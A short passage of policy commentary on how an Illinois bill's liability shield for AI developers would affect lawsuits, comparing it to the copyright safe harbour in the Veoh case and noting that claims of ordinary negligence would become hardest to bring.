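A liability shield does not block every lawsuit. Under the copyright safe harbour, Veoh still spent years in court over what it had known. Under the Illinois bill, a judge could confirm from a developer's website that it had published its safety documents, but deciding whether it had been reckless would usually require its internal records. Victims of a catastrophe could still reach discovery by alleging recklessness convincingly enough. They would find it hardest to sue over ordinary carelessness, which a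 duty of care is supposed to prevent.
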